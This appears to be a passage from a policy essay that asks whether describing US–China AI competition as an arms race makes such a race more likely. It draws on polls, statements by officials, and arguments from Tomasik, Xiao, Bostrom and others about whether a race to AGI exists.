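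If the warning about an arms race had any effect, it made people less keen to race, the opposite of what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. But the participants who read no article had also read about the arms race, so the experiment can't show the effect of the phrase itself.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found a shift the other way. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33 per cent of its respondents preferred policies for developing AI as quickly as possible. The project calls this a 14 per cent increase on their first answer, presumably meaning 14 percentage points. People's answers tend to shift when they are asked again after considering something alarming, and even then two-thirds of respondents did not choose the fastest development.

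Polls in 2026 suggest that Americans want the United States to lead in AI and also want rules for it. Of the 3,488 adults Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed in June, only 22 per cent said that it was not too or not at all important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race for dominance. But in an April 2026 poll described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, voters had to choose between the two, and most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

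These polls surveyed voters, but the people who might cut a safety test are managers, officers and officials. It is hard to find a case where any of them did so because of talk of a race rather than an actual competitor. Scharre thought the perception of a race could have this effect on armed forces, which seems plausible, but there is little direct evidence.

### How does it sound to the other side?

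The United States published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a few days before an international AI conference opened in Shanghai. The plan opens with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and it calls for the government, especially the Department of Defense, to buy AI faster. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one of the meetings said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. That is how talk of a race could make cooperation harder, but the evidence here is a single remark, reported by an American who was there.

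Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a fuller account in *Beyond the AI Race*. Once people think of AI as a contest, she argues, each side interprets even the other's precautions as strategic moves. AI makes this worse because its failures can look deliberate. A government that already expects an attack may mistake a malfunction for one, and it will have little time to check. In Richardson's terms, she is describing a rise in the reaction coefficients, the more dangerous of the two effects.

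Talk of a race can also expose politicians to criticism at home for supporting cooperation. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation at an event with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

But the rivals kept talking to each other. GovAI noted that in 2018, when the phrase was already common, Chinese officials, companies and academics were signalling that they would cooperate on some issues. Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, which Conn had found mostly Western a year earlier. The Chinese government spoke of banning the use of lethal autonomous weapons, though a ban on use alone would leave countries free to build them.

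In 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Transformer reported that he was also due to lead the official AI talks that Washington and Beijing were considering. Axios reported that in September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. Talk of dominance evidently did not prevent the dialogue, though it may have delayed it or narrowed what the two sides could discuss.

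### Would people believe a different story?

The reception of Lee's book is discouraging. In his last chapter he warned against zero-sum thinking and asked readers to compare competition in AI to the early export of steam engines and light bulbs. But *The Economist* summarised his thesis as "In the struggle for AI supremacy, China will prevail." Zwetsloot and colleagues thought this was Lee's own fault, since the title and tone of the rest of the book suggested the opposite of his warning.

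In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, calls the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy". She proposes the Space Race as a better model because diplomacy turned that rivalry into a framework of rules. But people who want more competition also appeal to that history. Robert Work said that Chinese progress in AI should be a "Sputnik moment" for the United States, one that should prompt a national effort to win.

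Any alternative to the race label also has to account for the competition, which was real. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China, Russia and others were already investing significantly in AI to gain military power relative to their rivals. Like critics of the arms-race label, he calmly compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, but he drew a warning from the comparison. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first imagined its planes as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. Horowitz feared that the United States could likewise invent the technology and lose its lead to a country that adopted it better. An official who thinks of AI as the new electricity rather than as a weapon may still conclude that the country must hurry.

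For this reason, descriptions that acknowledge the rivalry seem more likely to last. Pascal and Hwang (2019), responding to a presidential candidate's claim that America was in danger of losing the AI arms race to China, recommended a mix of competition and cooperation. Xiao wants to manage risks separately from the competition over capabilities. She proposes small steps, such as exchanges on how to test AI for safety, joint exercises on system failures and an agreed vocabulary. The two governments could take these steps while still believing that they are competing.

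### The warners' own dilemma

The signatories of the 2015 letter could hardly have asked governments to prevent an arms race without mentioning one, and the letter brought autonomous weapons to the attention of people who had never heard of the CCW. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh opened his 2019 talk on racing and cooperating with Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

Tomasik had faced the problem in 2013, when his friend warned him that publicity might hasten the race to AGI. He considered keeping quiet and noted that one could promote international cooperation without explaining why. But he decided it was better to discuss the race openly, because he thought governments could not develop ways to verify an agreement unless they knew what technology they were dealing with, and a concrete scenario would persuade people better than a vague wish for harmony. He added that a race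 between governments might be better than a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers, who would find it even harder to coordinate.

He remained open to changing his mind, and later events give some support to his friend. According to Transformer, after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the belief spread among American policymakers that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first a "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom had used that term to explain why a race would be dangerous, but policymakers in Washington took it as a reason to win one. Some people who had worked on these ideas also moved into government. Jason Matheny, for example, researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute before working on technology policy in the Biden White House.

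It is hard to say how much the theorists contributed. ChatGPT would have alarmed officials without the work done at Oxford, and China's 2017 plan had already alarmed some of them. The companies also had their own reasons to spread the idea. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI could not compete without billions of dollars of public money. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

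The policy that followed tried to lengthen the American lead by denying China chips, not only to go faster. In the 2013 model with public information, a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions, so the policy could reduce the risk if the leader used its lead that way. But it could also raise enmity, which increases the risk.

Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* more directly blamed the people giving the warnings. It argued that the prospect of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, which helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. It also warned of an "actual arms race" in military AI. The editorial favoured less talk of the race for an all-powerful machine and more of the military race, so it evidently did not treat naming a race as always making it worse.

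If the race is real, it does separate harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race to superintelligence would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. Bostrom had made a similar point about rival teams in 2014. Tomasik noted that rival teams also wouldn't share advances in capability, which would slow everyone down. He could not tell whether this effect was larger than the loss of cooperation on safety.

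### Is there a race to AGI between the United States and China?

By 2025 and 2026 the critics had turned to the AGI race, which their predecessors of 2018 had mostly ignored. Transformer's article, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, makes the case that China is not clearly in it:

- China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national strategy for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It is about putting AI to use across industries.
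- The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.
- The government has made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power together, which a state-led AGI project would need.
- The Chinese company Zhipu AI raised around $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock-market launch, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

A government could leave a secret project out of its published plans, so not finding one there proves little. The lack of computing power for such a project is better evidence that none exists, because it would be difficult to hide. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in the 2013 model teams can race without governments taking part. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

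Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions the belief that the first country to build AGI wins permanently. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, explains why this belief matters. In the Second World War, the first country to build the atomic bomb would have had a decisive weapon. It is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War. Whether AI is a race therefore depends on whether it will be a weapon greater than the bomb, and on which of the two periods the present resembles.

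Grace (2026) makes a different objection in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. People in AI say they are racing, and they are going fast, but she doubts that speed serves even their selfish interests. If it doesn't, they are mistaken about their own interests, and outsiders might be able to talk them out of racing. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a team that cuts its precautions is responding correctly to its rivals, so persuasion alone would not help.

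Others think that the race is real. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. Other countries face a different contest, because none of them can build every part of the technology itself, and they can only choose whom to depend on. RAND's volume starts from competition for AGI, and one of its proposals for governing it is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

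The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) also sees two races, but divides them differently: one between a handful of companies and another between the two superpowers, with no meaningful regulation of either. The argument about China addresses only the second. If Beijing is not trying to build AGI, the United States has less reason to hurry, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still competing with each other.
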